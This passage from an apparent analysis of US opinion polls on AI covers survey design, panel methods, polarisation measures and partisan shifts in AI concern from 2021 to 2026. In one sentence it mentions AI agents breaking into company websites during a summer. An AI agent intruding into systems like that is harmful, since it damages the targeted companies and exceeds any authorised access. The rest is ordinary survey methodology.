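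Tracking fixed groups can also make worried and unworried people seem to be converging when they are not, an effect called *regression to the mean*. Some people who give a very worried answer at the first interview are having an unusually anxious day and will give a calmer answer next time. Answers to Annenberg's question on AI's expected impact had a correlation of 0.64 between the two surveys. At that correlation, a group that started 30 points above the average on a 100-point scale would be only about 19 points above it at the second interview (0.64 × 30), even if overall opinion had not changed. A pollster can avoid most of this effect by using the first interview only to form the groups and measuring change from the second.

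### Six questions and their order

A short poll can cover the main subjects with one question each. The wording in this table is a starting point.

| Subject | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | What is the most important problem facing the country? | In the person's own words |
| Concern | Does the growing use of AI make you more concerned, more excited, or both equally? | The three choices; not sure |
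| Catastrophe | How likely is it that AI will cause a disaster that kills over a million people in the next 20 years? | 0 (impossible) to 10 (certain); not sure |
| Pace | Are companies developing AI too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | The three choices; not sure |
| Policy | Should the law require outside safety tests before companies release their most advanced AI, or should companies decide for themselves? | The two choices; not sure |
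| Trusted party | Which party would handle AI better? | Democrats; Republicans; both the same; neither; not sure |

The salience question comes first because the other questions would remind people of AI. It also works better without a list of answers. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a 2008 experiment that asked voters which issue mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it without one. A list that includes AI would probably make AI look more important to people than it is. Asking whether AI will become a bigger issue doesn't measure salience, because the answer is a prediction about other people.

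The question about parties comes last because naming them could change the other answers. Pew once found that 88% of people were dissatisfied with the state of the country when asked straight after a question about President Bush, compared with 78% when they weren't. The order should also stay the same in every wave, because a change of order may look like a change of opinion.

Some published questions would work poorly in a tracking poll. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 80% of voters preferred careful development of AI to manage risks and 20% preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. Each option includes a reason, so news about China could change the result without changing how fast anyone wants AI to develop. Annenberg asks whether the government has done too little to regulate AI. If Congress passed a law, fewer people might say "too little",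 even if everyone still wanted the same rules. YouGov (2026) offers a balanced scale from "much more" to "much less" regulated, but people may have different regulations in mind. A question about one concrete policy doesn't depend on how much the government has already done, and it makes clear which regulation is meant.

Asking which party would handle AI better can make the public look more divided than it is if people can only choose between the two parties. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% thought Republicans would. When YouGov also offered "both the same" and "not sure" in June, 17% chose each party, 32% said both were about the same and 34% weren't sure. Most people had no party preference on AI. A fall in "both the same" and "not sure" would be an early sign of issue ownership, and a poll can detect it only by offering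 those answers.

Respondents may have different technologies in mind when asked about AI. secondraven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares a 2025 Ipsos poll, in which Americans split 42% to 41% on whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs, with a Pew survey in which 50% were more concerned than excited and only 10% were more excited than concerned. secondraven attributes the difference to what people take "AI" to mean, though the questions also differ. Starting every wave with the same one-sentence definition would at least stop the meaning from drifting as new products appear.

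### A slanted question and its repair

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, included a slanted item in its poll *AI Toplines* (2026). It told respondents that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems as they become more powerful and that Congress "should ensure this risk is addressed", then asked whether they agreed, and 84% did.

The item has three faults: it states the risk as a fact, asks about the risk and Congress at once, and asks people to agree with a statement. Pew notes that less educated and less informed people are more inclined to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, a tendency called *acquiescence bias*. *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) describes a common remedy, which is to offer answers about the subject itself, such as "very likely" or "not at all likely".

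Separating the two ideas gives two balanced questions:

- Some people think companies could lose control of the most powerful AI systems. Others think companies will be able to keep control of them. Which is closer to your view?
- Some people want a law that makes companies prove they can control a powerful AI system before they release it, because a failure could harm the public. Others oppose such a law, because it would delay useful products and give officials too much power. Do you support or oppose it?

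Both should offer "not sure", and half the respondents should see the two sides in reverse order. The institute's poll also included questions of this kind, and after people had read arguments on each side, 65% supported a formal safety review and 59% supported government testing. These are different policies, so the slant may not account for the whole drop from 84%. But the slanted item would still be a poor tracking question, because 87% of Democrats already agree with it and the figure would hardly rise even if they became far more worried.

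Changing the alternative offered in a balanced question can change the result. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 57% supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was one built without AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the alternative came with safeguards, although the ban was described identically. A campaign that improved the alternative between waves could mistake the effect of the new wording for a collapse in support.

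The core questions should leave out parties and politicians. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), another advocacy group's poll, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought states should be allowed to regulate AI, a gap of 10 points. A later question described a fight between the two parties over putting a ban on state AI laws into a defence bill. This time, 65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans agreed with the Democratic position, a gap of 33 points. The two questions differ in more than the party names, so the names may not explain all of the extra 23 points. To measure the names' effect, a pollster would have to split the sample at random and ask both halves the same question, naming the parties to only one half.

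The way pollsters analyse "not sure" answers can also hide or misrepresent a change in opinion. Suppose 30% of Republicans support a law, 30% oppose it and 40% aren't sure, and then everyone who was unsure comes to oppose it. Republican opposition has more than doubled, but support is still 30%, so the shift doesn't affect the usual measure, the gap in support between the parties. A pollster who leaves out the unsure would see support fall from 50% to 30% and might think that supporters had changed their minds. Reporting all three shares for each party avoids both mistakes.

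If the wording has to change, perhaps because a bill has passed, the pollster should ask a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new one. Pew Research Center (2026) assigned people at random to two forms of its February AI survey, which makes such comparisons possible. An American election survey did something similar in 1980 when it rewrote its abortion question, and the new version divided people slightly more. Without the overlap, that difference would have looked like polarisation. One overlapping wave may not be enough. With 500 people in each party, the estimated effect of new wording on the gap between the parties has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is worth running both versions for several waves.

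### Fresh samples and panels

A pollster can question new people in each wave or return to the same people, a *panel*. Fresh samples keep up with the population and include people who have never thought about AI. But part of any change between two fresh samples comes from having different people in them. A panel removes much of that noise because it compares each person's answer with their own earlier one. If *r* is the correlation between people's answers in two waves, the margin of error on a change is √(1 − *r*) times as large as with fresh samples of the same size. At a correlation of 0.55, the 8.8-point margin for two polls with 500 people per party falls to 5.9 points.

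Annenberg surveyed 1,241 people twice in 2026. Their opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 points between the surveys, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. Treating the two surveys as separate samples gives a rise of 11.8 points, with a margin of 4.9. Separate samples would have needed nearly twice as many people to be as precise.

A panel also shows changes that cancel out. If 10% of Republicans become worried and another 10% stop worrying, polls of fresh samples show no change, but a panel shows that 20% changed their minds.

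Panels become less representative over time. People who answer questions about AI every few months may start to follow the subject, and some drop out. Annenberg kept 93% of its respondents after four months. At that rate, a panel interviewed every four months would keep only 65% after two years, so checking who has left matters even more than in a message test. The best design is probably a panel with some new respondents in each wave. If the new respondents answer differently from existing members of the same party and background, the panel itself is distorting the results.

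### When people change party

Panels are especially useful for detecting sorting caused by people changing party. Suppose a poll interviews 500 Democrats, 200 independents and 500 Republicans and asks whether they are worried about AI. By the second interview, nobody's opinion has changed, but 50 worried Republicans now call themselves independents.

| Worried about AI | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Partisan gap |
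|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interview | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | +10 |
| Second interview, by current party | 300 of 500 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) | 200 of 450 (44.4%) | +15.6 |
| Second interview, by party at first interview | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | +10 |

If we group respondents by their current party, Republicans seem to have become less worried. But the gap between the parties doesn't change if we use the party each person gave at the first interview, so the extra 5.6 points come entirely from people changing party. In a real poll, opinions and party labels would both change, and comparing the two gaps would show how much each contributed.

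Polls that survey new people each time offer only clues that worried Republicans are leaving the party, such as a shrinking share of Republicans, more worried independents and a flat national figure. Asking people how they voted in 2024 helps because a past vote can't change, though people may misremember it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center used party answers from an earlier survey, which is the safest method. Current party still matters, because if Republicans who worry about AI keep leaving the party, a campaign will have fewer allies in Republican primaries, even if its messages have persuaded everyone they reached.

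### Measures beyond the gap

The gap between two percentages omits most of the information in a set of answers. In *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996) proposed four measures of polarisation: how far opinions spread, whether they form two peaks, whether opinions on different issues are correlated, and whether opinions are correlated with group identity.

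*Spread* is the variance, the average squared distance of people's answers from the mean. *Two-peakedness* can be measured with a statistic called kurtosis:

kurtosis = (average fourth power of the distance from the mean ÷ variance²) − 3

Kurtosis is 0 for a normal bell curve and approaches −2 as answers split into two equal camps. The table applies both measures to 100 people's answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

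| People giving each answer, 1 to 5 | Variance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 40, 20, 10 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 2.0 | −1.3 |
| 0, 50, 0, 50, 0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 50, 0, 0, 0, 50 | 4.0 | −2.0 |

If the public went from the top row to the third, it would have split into two camps, yet the variance would fall. Kurtosis would detect the split but couldn't distinguish two camps that nearly agree from two at opposite extremes. It is also useless for yes-or-no questions, where an even split always gives −2, so at least one question needs a longer scale. Neither measure shows who is in each camp, so both parties could be evenly divided between the camps.

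*Overlap* compares the two parties' full sets of answers. It takes the smaller of the two parties' shares for each answer and adds these up. The total ranges from 0%, when the parties have no answer in common, to 100%, when their shares are identical. Overlap can reveal a difference that averages hide. If every Democrat answers 3, while half of Republicans answer 1 and half answer 5, the averages are equal but the overlap is zero. However, the overlap would also be zero if every Democrat answered 3 and every Republican answered 2, even though those answers are adjacent. Chance differences between samples also lower overlap, particularly when the groups are small.

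DiMaggio and colleagues argue that a difference between two groups is likely to cause conflict only if it is large and each group is fairly united, because a divided group has trouble agreeing on a common position. A party with a libertarian wing and an anti-technology wing might therefore have an average view on AI far from its opponents' even though its own members disagree with one another.

The *tie between opinion and party* is the correlation between them. It uses every answer on the scale, but it can rise even if no one is persuaded. In the example of the 50 Republicans who left, the correlation between worrying about AI and being a Democrat rather than a Republican rises from 0.10 to 0.16. Using each person's party at their first interview removes this effect.

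Opinions on AI may also become tied to opinions on other issues, which DiMaggio and colleagues call *constraint*. They imagine a country where everyone holds extreme views but picks each one by flipping a coin. Every issue would divide the public as deeply as possible, but into different camps each time, so the result would be gridlock rather than civil strife. A tracking poll can measure constraint by asking one question about immigration and one about climate change. If those answers increasingly predict views on AI safety, AI is joining an existing package of party positions. Constraint doesn't show how far apart people are.

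Whether American opinion as a whole appeared to have polarised depended on the measure. In about 20 years of surveys, DiMaggio and colleagues found little evidence of polarisation except on abortion and between supporters of the two parties. Evans (2003), in *Have Americans' Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, again found little general polarisation with newer data. Baldassarri and Gelman (2011), in *Partisans Without Constraint*, conclude that opinions had become no more spread out over two or three decades but that the electorate had become more partisan. A campaign that tracked only the spread of opinion would have missed this partisan division, which is the kind that matters most in Congress.

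### Weighting, pooled waves and online samples

Changing the weights between waves can create a false trend, so the pollster should use the same population targets in every wave and, if it adopts a better method, recalculate the earlier waves with it. Party is the hardest target. In the example above, forcing the second poll back to 500 Republicans and 200 independents would make national worry seem to fall by 0.6 points, because the remaining Republicans, who worry less, would count for more. YouGov avoids this by weighting to the party people gave around November 2024. Even when each party's share is right, the gap between parties will be wrong if the Republicans in the sample are too old or too educated.

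Combining several waves makes it possible to track small groups, but it delays the detection of change. With 500 fresh respondents per party each month, comparing the latest three polls combined with the previous three reduces the 8.8-point margin to 5.1. But if opinion changes suddenly in the last month, the combined figure shows only a third of the change. Combining waves helps much less with a panel, because interviewing the same person three times adds little new information about the public. If answers have a correlation of 0.6 between waves, interviewing 500 people three times gives about the same precision as interviewing 680 different people once, rather than 1,500. Fresh samples are therefore better for estimating opinion in a small group, while panels are better for measuring change.

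Cheap online polls often rely on people who signed up to take surveys, and some of them click without reading. If a tenth of each party answers a two-way question at random, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 18. That is tolerable if the proportion of random answers stays constant, but if it falls because the survey company has cleaned up its panel, the parties will seem to move apart. The AI Policy Institute weights respondents partly by whether they pass attention checks. Whatever rule a campaign adopts should stay the same throughout. Heavy weighting is also a warning sign. In YouGov's June poll, the person with the largest weight counted about 127 times as much as the person with the smallest.

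Which age group appears most worried may also depend on the kind of sample. In AI Policy Institute's online poll, concern about AI rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those aged 65 and over. Annenberg, which recruits its panel by random sampling, found that 47% of adults under 30 expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, compared with 30% of the oldest group. The polls asked different questions, so sampling may not explain the difference. A campaign using a cheap panel could check whether it does by asking the panel and a random sample an identical question in the same week.

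### Finding out whether the campaign caused the change

Even a perfect tracking poll can't show that a campaign caused a change. Suppose that Republican support for a safety law falls from 50% to 44% in the three months after an advertising campaign begins. The president may have attacked the law in those months, or a developer may have proposed a data centre. Asking people whether they saw the advertisements doesn't show whether the advertisements caused the fall, because people who remember political advertisements tend to be more interested in politics to begin with.

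A comparison with places that didn't get the advertisements is much better. If Republican support fell from 50% to 46% there, then support would probably have fallen by 4 of the 6 points anyway, and the estimated effect of the campaign is −2 points. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that both sets of places would have changed equally without the campaign. That is doubtful if the campaign chose where to advertise, since it probably chose places where it expected to do well. Choosing the places at random makes the assumption much safer.

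Researchers led by Matthew Goldberg ran an experiment of this type on climate change, showing online videos designed for Republicans in selected ZIP codes of two competitive congressional districts, Missouri's 2nd and Georgia's 7th. Grist reports that an advertising company aimed the videos at conservatives in the middle of the range of opinion on climate change. According to *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021), the advertisements ran for a month, and surveys of 1,600 residents before and after found that Republicans' understanding of the dangers had risen by several percentage points. The Journalist's Resource adds that the videos also convinced some Democrats. The result is encouraging for a campaign with a carefully aimed message, but it comes from two districts and is little evidence of how people would react to a frightening advertisement shown to everyone.

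A campaign that wants to reach the whole country eventually can stagger its advertising. It might divide a state into ten regions and start in two of them each month, in random order. Regions still waiting serve as the comparison for those that have started. The number of regions matters more than the number of interviews, because people in the same place hear the same local news. If a campaign interviews 100 people in each of 20 regions, and the correlation between answers within a region is only 0.02, the sampling variance is about three times (1 + 99 × 0.02) what it would be if the answers were independent. The 2,000 interviews are then about as precise as 670 independent ones. Forty regions with 50 interviews each would be about as precise as 1,010.

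Regional experiments can measure how an advertisement changes the people who see it, but they can't detect the most dangerous kind of backlash, in which the advertisement changes what party leaders say. If an advertisement in Ohio provokes the president to denounce AI safety on national television, Republicans in the comparison regions hear him too. Their support falls everywhere, so the experiment shows no effect. To detect this kind of backlash, a campaign has to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether leaders cite the advertisement when they attack the law, and whether Republican opinion after their speeches shifts on AI but not on technologies they didn't mention.

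## What polls from 2021 to 2026 show about party differences

In 2023 Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, but by 2026 Democrats were more worried. The parties are still closer on AI than they were in 2021, and large majorities in both support safety rules when a pollster describes them. Many of the questions were asked only once, so the gap between the parties is easier to measure than any change in it.

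### Pew's question on concern

Pew Research Center (2026) asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table gives the percentage of each party, including leaners, who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 45 | −14 | 37 |
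| 2022 | 31 | 45 | −14 | 38 |
| 2023 | 46 | 59 | −13 | 52 |
| 2024 | 46 | 55 | −9 | 51 |
| 2025 | 51 | 50 | +1 | 50 |
| 2026 | 56 | 49 | +7 | 52 |

Between 2023 and 2026 the gap between the parties moved 20 points, from −13 to +7, while the national figure ended where it began. A campaign that tracked only the size of the gap would have seen it fall from 13 points to 7 and thought the parties were converging. They did converge until 2025, when Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported a near-tie of 50% and 51% in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, but they have moved apart since.

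The gap between the parties barely changed during the largest rise in concern. Pew's 2022 survey took place in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and its 2023 survey ended in early August. In those eight months, concern rose by 15 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans. The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared in that period, and whatever caused the rise affected both parties about equally.

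After 2023 the parties moved in opposite directions. The gap between them changed most between August 2024 and June 2025, by 10 points. Trump won the presidency and returned to office in that period, which would be consistent with people following party cues.

### Checking the 20-point shift

The 2023 survey had 11,201 respondents. Pew Research Center lists margins of error of 1.8 and 2.0 points for two groups of about 5,600 people each, so 2 points is a reasonable estimate for each party that year. In 2026 the margins were 2.6 points for Democrats and 2.8 for Republicans. Treating the surveys as separate samples, the margin on the change in the gap is:

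√(2.0² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.8²) = 4.8 points

The true shift was therefore probably between 15 and 25 points. Pew's rounding of each share to a whole number could add or remove up to 2 points, but neither that nor chance comes close to explaining a 20-point shift.

There is very good evidence that the parties changed places, but only moderate evidence that they have begun to separate again. The 2025 survey had 5,023 respondents, which implies a margin of error of about 2.4 points for each party. The gap grew by 6 points between 2025 and 2026, and the margin of error on that change is about 5 points, so rounding alone could bring the change within the margin.

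The shift was larger at the ideological ends of the parties. Pew Research Center found an 18-point rise among liberal Democrats, to 63%, and a 14-point fall among conservative Republicans, a relative shift of 32 points in three years. Pew doesn't list margins of error for these groups, but if each had 2,500 people in 2023 and 800 in 2026, the margin on the 32-point shift would be about 7 points.

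Changes in method are unlikely to explain much of this. Pew Research Center asked the same question in 2023 (*Survey question wording and topline*) and 2026, and randomised the order of the first two answers both times. A different company, SSRS, carried out the 2026 survey and interviewed 126 of the 3,488 respondents by telephone, whereas everyone in 2023 answered online. By 2026, Pew had also started weighting its sample to match how people voted in 2024. These changes could move a party's figure slightly, but they would have to raise the Democrats' figure and lower the Republicans' by similar amounts to produce the pattern in the table.

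People changing party can't account for most of the movement either. In a group of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans with the 2023 levels of concern, ten worried Republicans and ten unworried Democrats would have to swap parties to produce the 2026 levels without anybody changing their mind about AI. A tenth of each party would have to switch within three years, with no unworried Republicans or worried Democrats among them. Some people surely did switch, but most of the movement must come from people who changed their answers.

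The national spread of answers hardly changed. In 2023, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 36% felt both equally and 10% were more excited. In 2026 the shares were 52%, 37% and 9%. Americans as a whole had become no more extreme about AI, but the link between party and their answers had reversed, a pattern that was starting to look like sorting.

### What Republicans stopped saying

On Pew's question, Republicans moved mostly from concern about AI to mixed feelings. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Republicans who felt equally concerned and excited rose from 31% to 40%, while the share who were more excited than concerned rose only from 9% to 10%.

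A Republican can make that change without becoming less worried, because Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement. Someone who worries as much as before but has started to find a chatbot useful might move from "more concerned" to "equally". Fox News asks how worried people are, without mentioning excitement, and gets a different trend. In December 2025, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. Worry rose by 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents. If the parties were about equal in size, it would have risen by only two or three points among Republicans.

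Both pollsters found that Democrats moved towards concern more than Republicans did. Their results differ on whether Republicans became less concerned, which is the question that matters most to a campaign worried about backfire. On Fox's measure, Republicans became more concerned, but by less than Democrats did. The doubters in Coppock's experiments likewise moved in the same direction as everyone else, but less far.

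### Other questions that pollsters have repeated

The concern series doesn't show whether Democrats have become more pessimistic about AI in general or only about its role in daily life, and concern about daily life is different from fear of a catastrophe. Pew has asked twice, in 2024 and 2026, whether AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The share of Democrats expecting fewer jobs rose from 58% to 75%, while the Republican share barely changed, from 70% to 68%. The national figure rose from 64% to 71%.

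Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a similar reversal in confidence. The share of Democrats with confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% between 2024 and 2026, while the Republican share rose from 45% to 56%. The overall share barely changed. Rutgers surveyed 5,154 adults online for the latest wave, in July and August 2026. They were volunteers rather than a random sample, but Pew found the same reversal with a randomly recruited panel, so the sampling method is unlikely to have caused it.

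The Annenberg Public Policy Center has asked three relevant questions twice, though only four months apart.

| Question | Earlier gap | Later gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | −13 (2023) | +7 (2026) | +20 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs (Pew Research Center) | −12 (2024) | +7 (2026) | +19 |
| Confidence in AI (Rutgers) | +11 (2024) | −12 (2026) | −23 |
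| AI's impact on the country will be negative (Annenberg) | +7 (spring 2026) | +5 (summer 2026) | −2 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | +24 (spring 2026) | +22 (summer 2026) | −2 |
| Opposes new data centres nearby (Annenberg) | +18 (spring 2026) | +15 (summer 2026) | −3 |

The first three rows show the same pattern, with the sign reversed for confidence because it is the opposite of worry. Chance could explain the changes in the gap in the last three rows, since their margin of error is about 8 points even after allowing for most respondents being the same people.

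Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to local data centres rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. By the second survey, most Republicans were opposed, and the gap between the parties had not widened. This is the clearest recent example of opinion in both parties moving in the same direction on an AI question, and it happened in an election year when Democratic candidates were campaigning on the subject.

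On the summer survey's regulation question, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little, while few in either party said it had done too much (8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans). Instead, more Republicans than Democrats chose "about the right amount" (31% against 12%). Since a Republican administration was in charge, some of those Republicans may have been expressing satisfaction with the president rather than a view on safety rules.

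Annenberg also asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life, about half of them in each survey. More Democrats than Republicans expected harm in every area. The gap was widest for the environment (58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans) and also large for jobs (66% and 50%), but it was only 6 points for mental health and 4 for medical research. Democrats were therefore more pessimistic about AI in general, but the difference was largest on subjects that already divided the parties.

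### The gap depends on the kind of question

The remaining American polls differ in date and in whom they questioned. On 24–28 September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked adults about the pace of AI development. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives the results by party. Fox News (2026) questioned 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May. The Program for Public Consultation (2026) at the University of Maryland questioned 2,509 adults in February. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) commissioned a telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, taken on 7–15 October. The oldest is the University of Massachusetts poll of April 2025 by Eichen and colleagues.

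| What people agreed with | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose building more data centres | Atlanta Journal-Constitution (Georgia) | 79 | 47 | +32 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, in Pointer | 76 | 54 | +22 |
| Government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | Atlanta Journal-Constitution (Georgia) | 82 | 61 | +21 |
| The US should coordinate AI rules with other countries, rather than act alone | Fox News | about 60 | about 40 | about +20 |
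| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues | 60 | 53 | +7 |
| Protecting the public should come before promoting innovation | Fox News | 83 | 77 | +6 |
| Create a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI | Program for Public Consultation | 85 | 79 | +6 |
| Make a treaty to regulate large-scale AI | Program for Public Consultation | 82 | 78 | +4 |
| Require labels on deepfakes | Program for Public Consultation | 88 | 89 | −1 |

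The gaps of 20 points or more are far too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. Those of 4 to 7 points are close to the margin of error, and any one of them could reflect no real difference. Democrats lead in most of them, though, so a small lead on these questions is probably real.

Republicans' views of the pace of AI vary a good deal from poll to poll. YouGov (2026) found in mid-May that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, a gap of 9 points. Three weeks later, YouGov asked a similar question and got 71% and 66%. The first set of answers adds up to 100% and the second doesn't, so the second poll probably let people say they weren't sure. That option could account for the entire apparent 6-point fall in Democratic worry.

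In AP-NORC's September poll, the Democratic share was about the same as in the mid-May poll, but the Republican share was 14 points lower. If both polls had about 450 people from each party, the difference in the party gap between the two polls would be just outside the margin of error. Republicans may have become less worried over a summer in which AI agents broke into company websites and the president argued against slowing down. They may also have answered differently because a different firm ran the poll, so the two polls don't establish a trend.

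Pollsters agree that Democrats are more likely to say AI is moving "too fast", but their findings on age differ. AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried about the pace than people over 60, while Fox News found in January that people over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to call it too fast.

**Human control and safety.** AP-NORC also asked what the government should treat as important. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. This suggests that the parties disagree less about whether AI needs to be controlled than about what they would give up to control it.

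Fox's question on innovation forces that choice, and 77% of Republicans still put protecting the public first. But it sets the public interest against innovation in general, without mentioning China, jobs or any downside. An older poll shows how much the description of the choice matters. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 people whether they preferred a careful approach to AI or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful systems. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 75% of each party chose the careful approach. The question defined the careful approach as stopping the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, a description especially likely to appeal to Republicans.

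**Regulation and treaties.** In Fox's poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. But when the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation proposed a treaty, 78% of Republicans supported it. Fox's wording made the question about national independence, which the parties have long argued over. The Maryland question described a purpose, which people could approve of without thinking much about sovereignty.

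The Maryland surveys also differ from ordinary polls in that they inform people about a proposal and have them deliberate before they answer. This makes them more useful for predicting how voters might react to a bill they have had explained to them than how they will react to a headline. The programme says it chose its questions because earlier surveys had found majorities in both parties in favour, so the list can't show how common such agreement is. Even so, the agreement is wide. Across 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, the lowest Republican support for a federal agency was 66%.

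The Georgia poll and Annenberg's national survey found similar party gaps, of 21 and 22 points, on whether the government should do more. Eichen and colleagues found a 12-point gap on strict regulation in April 2025. The gap may have grown, but "strict regulation" and "more regulation than now" are different questions.

The 32-point party gap on data centres in Georgia is twice the gap Annenberg found. Annenberg asked about centres "in your area" and let people answer "neither", while the Georgia question was about additional construction. Georgia also had a contested Senate race, and its poll took place three months later, just before the election. If party campaigning widens gaps on AI, one would expect to see it first in a race like this, but a single state poll can't show how much of the difference comes from the campaign and how much from the wording.

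**Threats to humanity.** Two polls have asked about extinction or something like it. In August 2023 YouGov found that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In the University of Massachusetts poll of April 2025, the shares were lower and the signed gap was +7 instead of −3, a change that resembles the crossing in Pew's polls. The lower shares don't mean that fear of extinction has fallen, because far more people will agree that something "could someday" happen than that it will. The change in the gap is also about as large as two ordinary polls would produce by chance. This is the most important question in the section for a campaign on catastrophic risk, but the evidence on it is among the weakest.

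Most voters in both parties distrust the AI industry. In a December 2025 Demand Progress poll of 2,257 voters, described in Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025), 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy. Only 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to give safety enough priority. The same poll found a 33-point gap on a question that named the two parties, so a campaign could make these voters look united or divided by choosing which question to quote.

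### Confidence in whoever is in charge

People's trust in the government to regulate AI depends more on which party holds the White House than on their views about AI. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report the reverse pattern for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans trusted. Democrats' greater trust in the EU suggests that their low trust in the United States didn't come simply from a loss of faith in regulators.

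By February 2026 Pew Research Center had reported the change under the headline *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). In June CBS News found that most Democrats and independents doubted the government would ensure people used AI appropriately, while Republicans were divided. National opinion has changed less. In Fox's January poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a share roughly unchanged since 2023.

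Democrats are the keenest on regulation but doubt that this administration would enforce a law, so a campaign can easily mistake their falling confidence for falling support for federal rules. The gap in confidence between the parties would probably reverse again under a Democratic president, even if nobody's view of the technology changed.

### Which party people trust, and how much they care

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In September, after months of election campaigning, AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. YouGov also found a tie in June. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from early March, voters had little faith in either party's handling of AI (Washington Times, 2026).

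Fox's April poll, which didn't offer the extra answers that YouGov did, gave the Democrats a small lead, and 84% of Republicans chose their own party. When AP-NORC offered "neither", only about half of each party's supporters said their own party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten chose neither.

AP-NORC also found that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The Democrats had gained almost no trust as a result, perhaps because people can disapprove of a president's policy without knowing what the other party would do.

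Pollsters disagree more about salience, largely because they measure different things. In Fox's May poll, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but a respondent can call every other problem urgent too. Similarly, most of AP-NORC's respondents rated human control, workers, the environment and the economy as highly important. Neither result shows that anyone would put AI ahead of prices or immigration when voting. Pew's survey before the midterms, whose title described the economy as "front and center", is a better guide to what voters were comparing AI with.

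### The exit poll

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports. Democrats alone can't account for that share. Even if half the voters were Democrats and all of them agreed, a third of the other voters must have agreed too, and the real share was surely higher. In NBC's March poll, 57% had said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The two polls used different samples and slightly different questions, so the figures only suggest a rise.

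Exit polls are also weak evidence of which issues won an election. Voters who call AI a major factor in their decision could lean Democratic even if AI won the party no votes, because Democrats were already more worried about AI. Suppose 1,000 people vote, half for each party, and 30% of the Democrats and 15% of the Republicans name AI as a major factor. Those 150 Democrats and 75 Republicans favour the Democrats by two to one, but all of them might have voted the same way if AI had never come up.

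Voters also explain their choices after making them. Someone who has always voted Democratic and has just heard the candidate attack data centres for six weeks may sincerely tick AI on a list of reasons for their vote.

To find votes that AI changed, a pollster would have to interview the same people before and after the campaign and look for those who switched. If ten of the 225 voters in the example had planned in the spring to vote Republican, then AI could have moved at most ten votes among them, or 1% of the total, and some of those ten might have switched because of prices. A 1% shift can decide a close race, so AI could still have mattered, but the party lean of the whole 225 doesn't show how many votes it changed.

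### Britain and other countries

The best comparison between Britain and the United States comes from an experiment in seven countries. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, including 2,029 in Britain and 2,012 in the United States. They showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, gave authority to either government or companies, and worked at either national or international level. These features varied at random, so the researchers could calculate how much each one affected people's choices.

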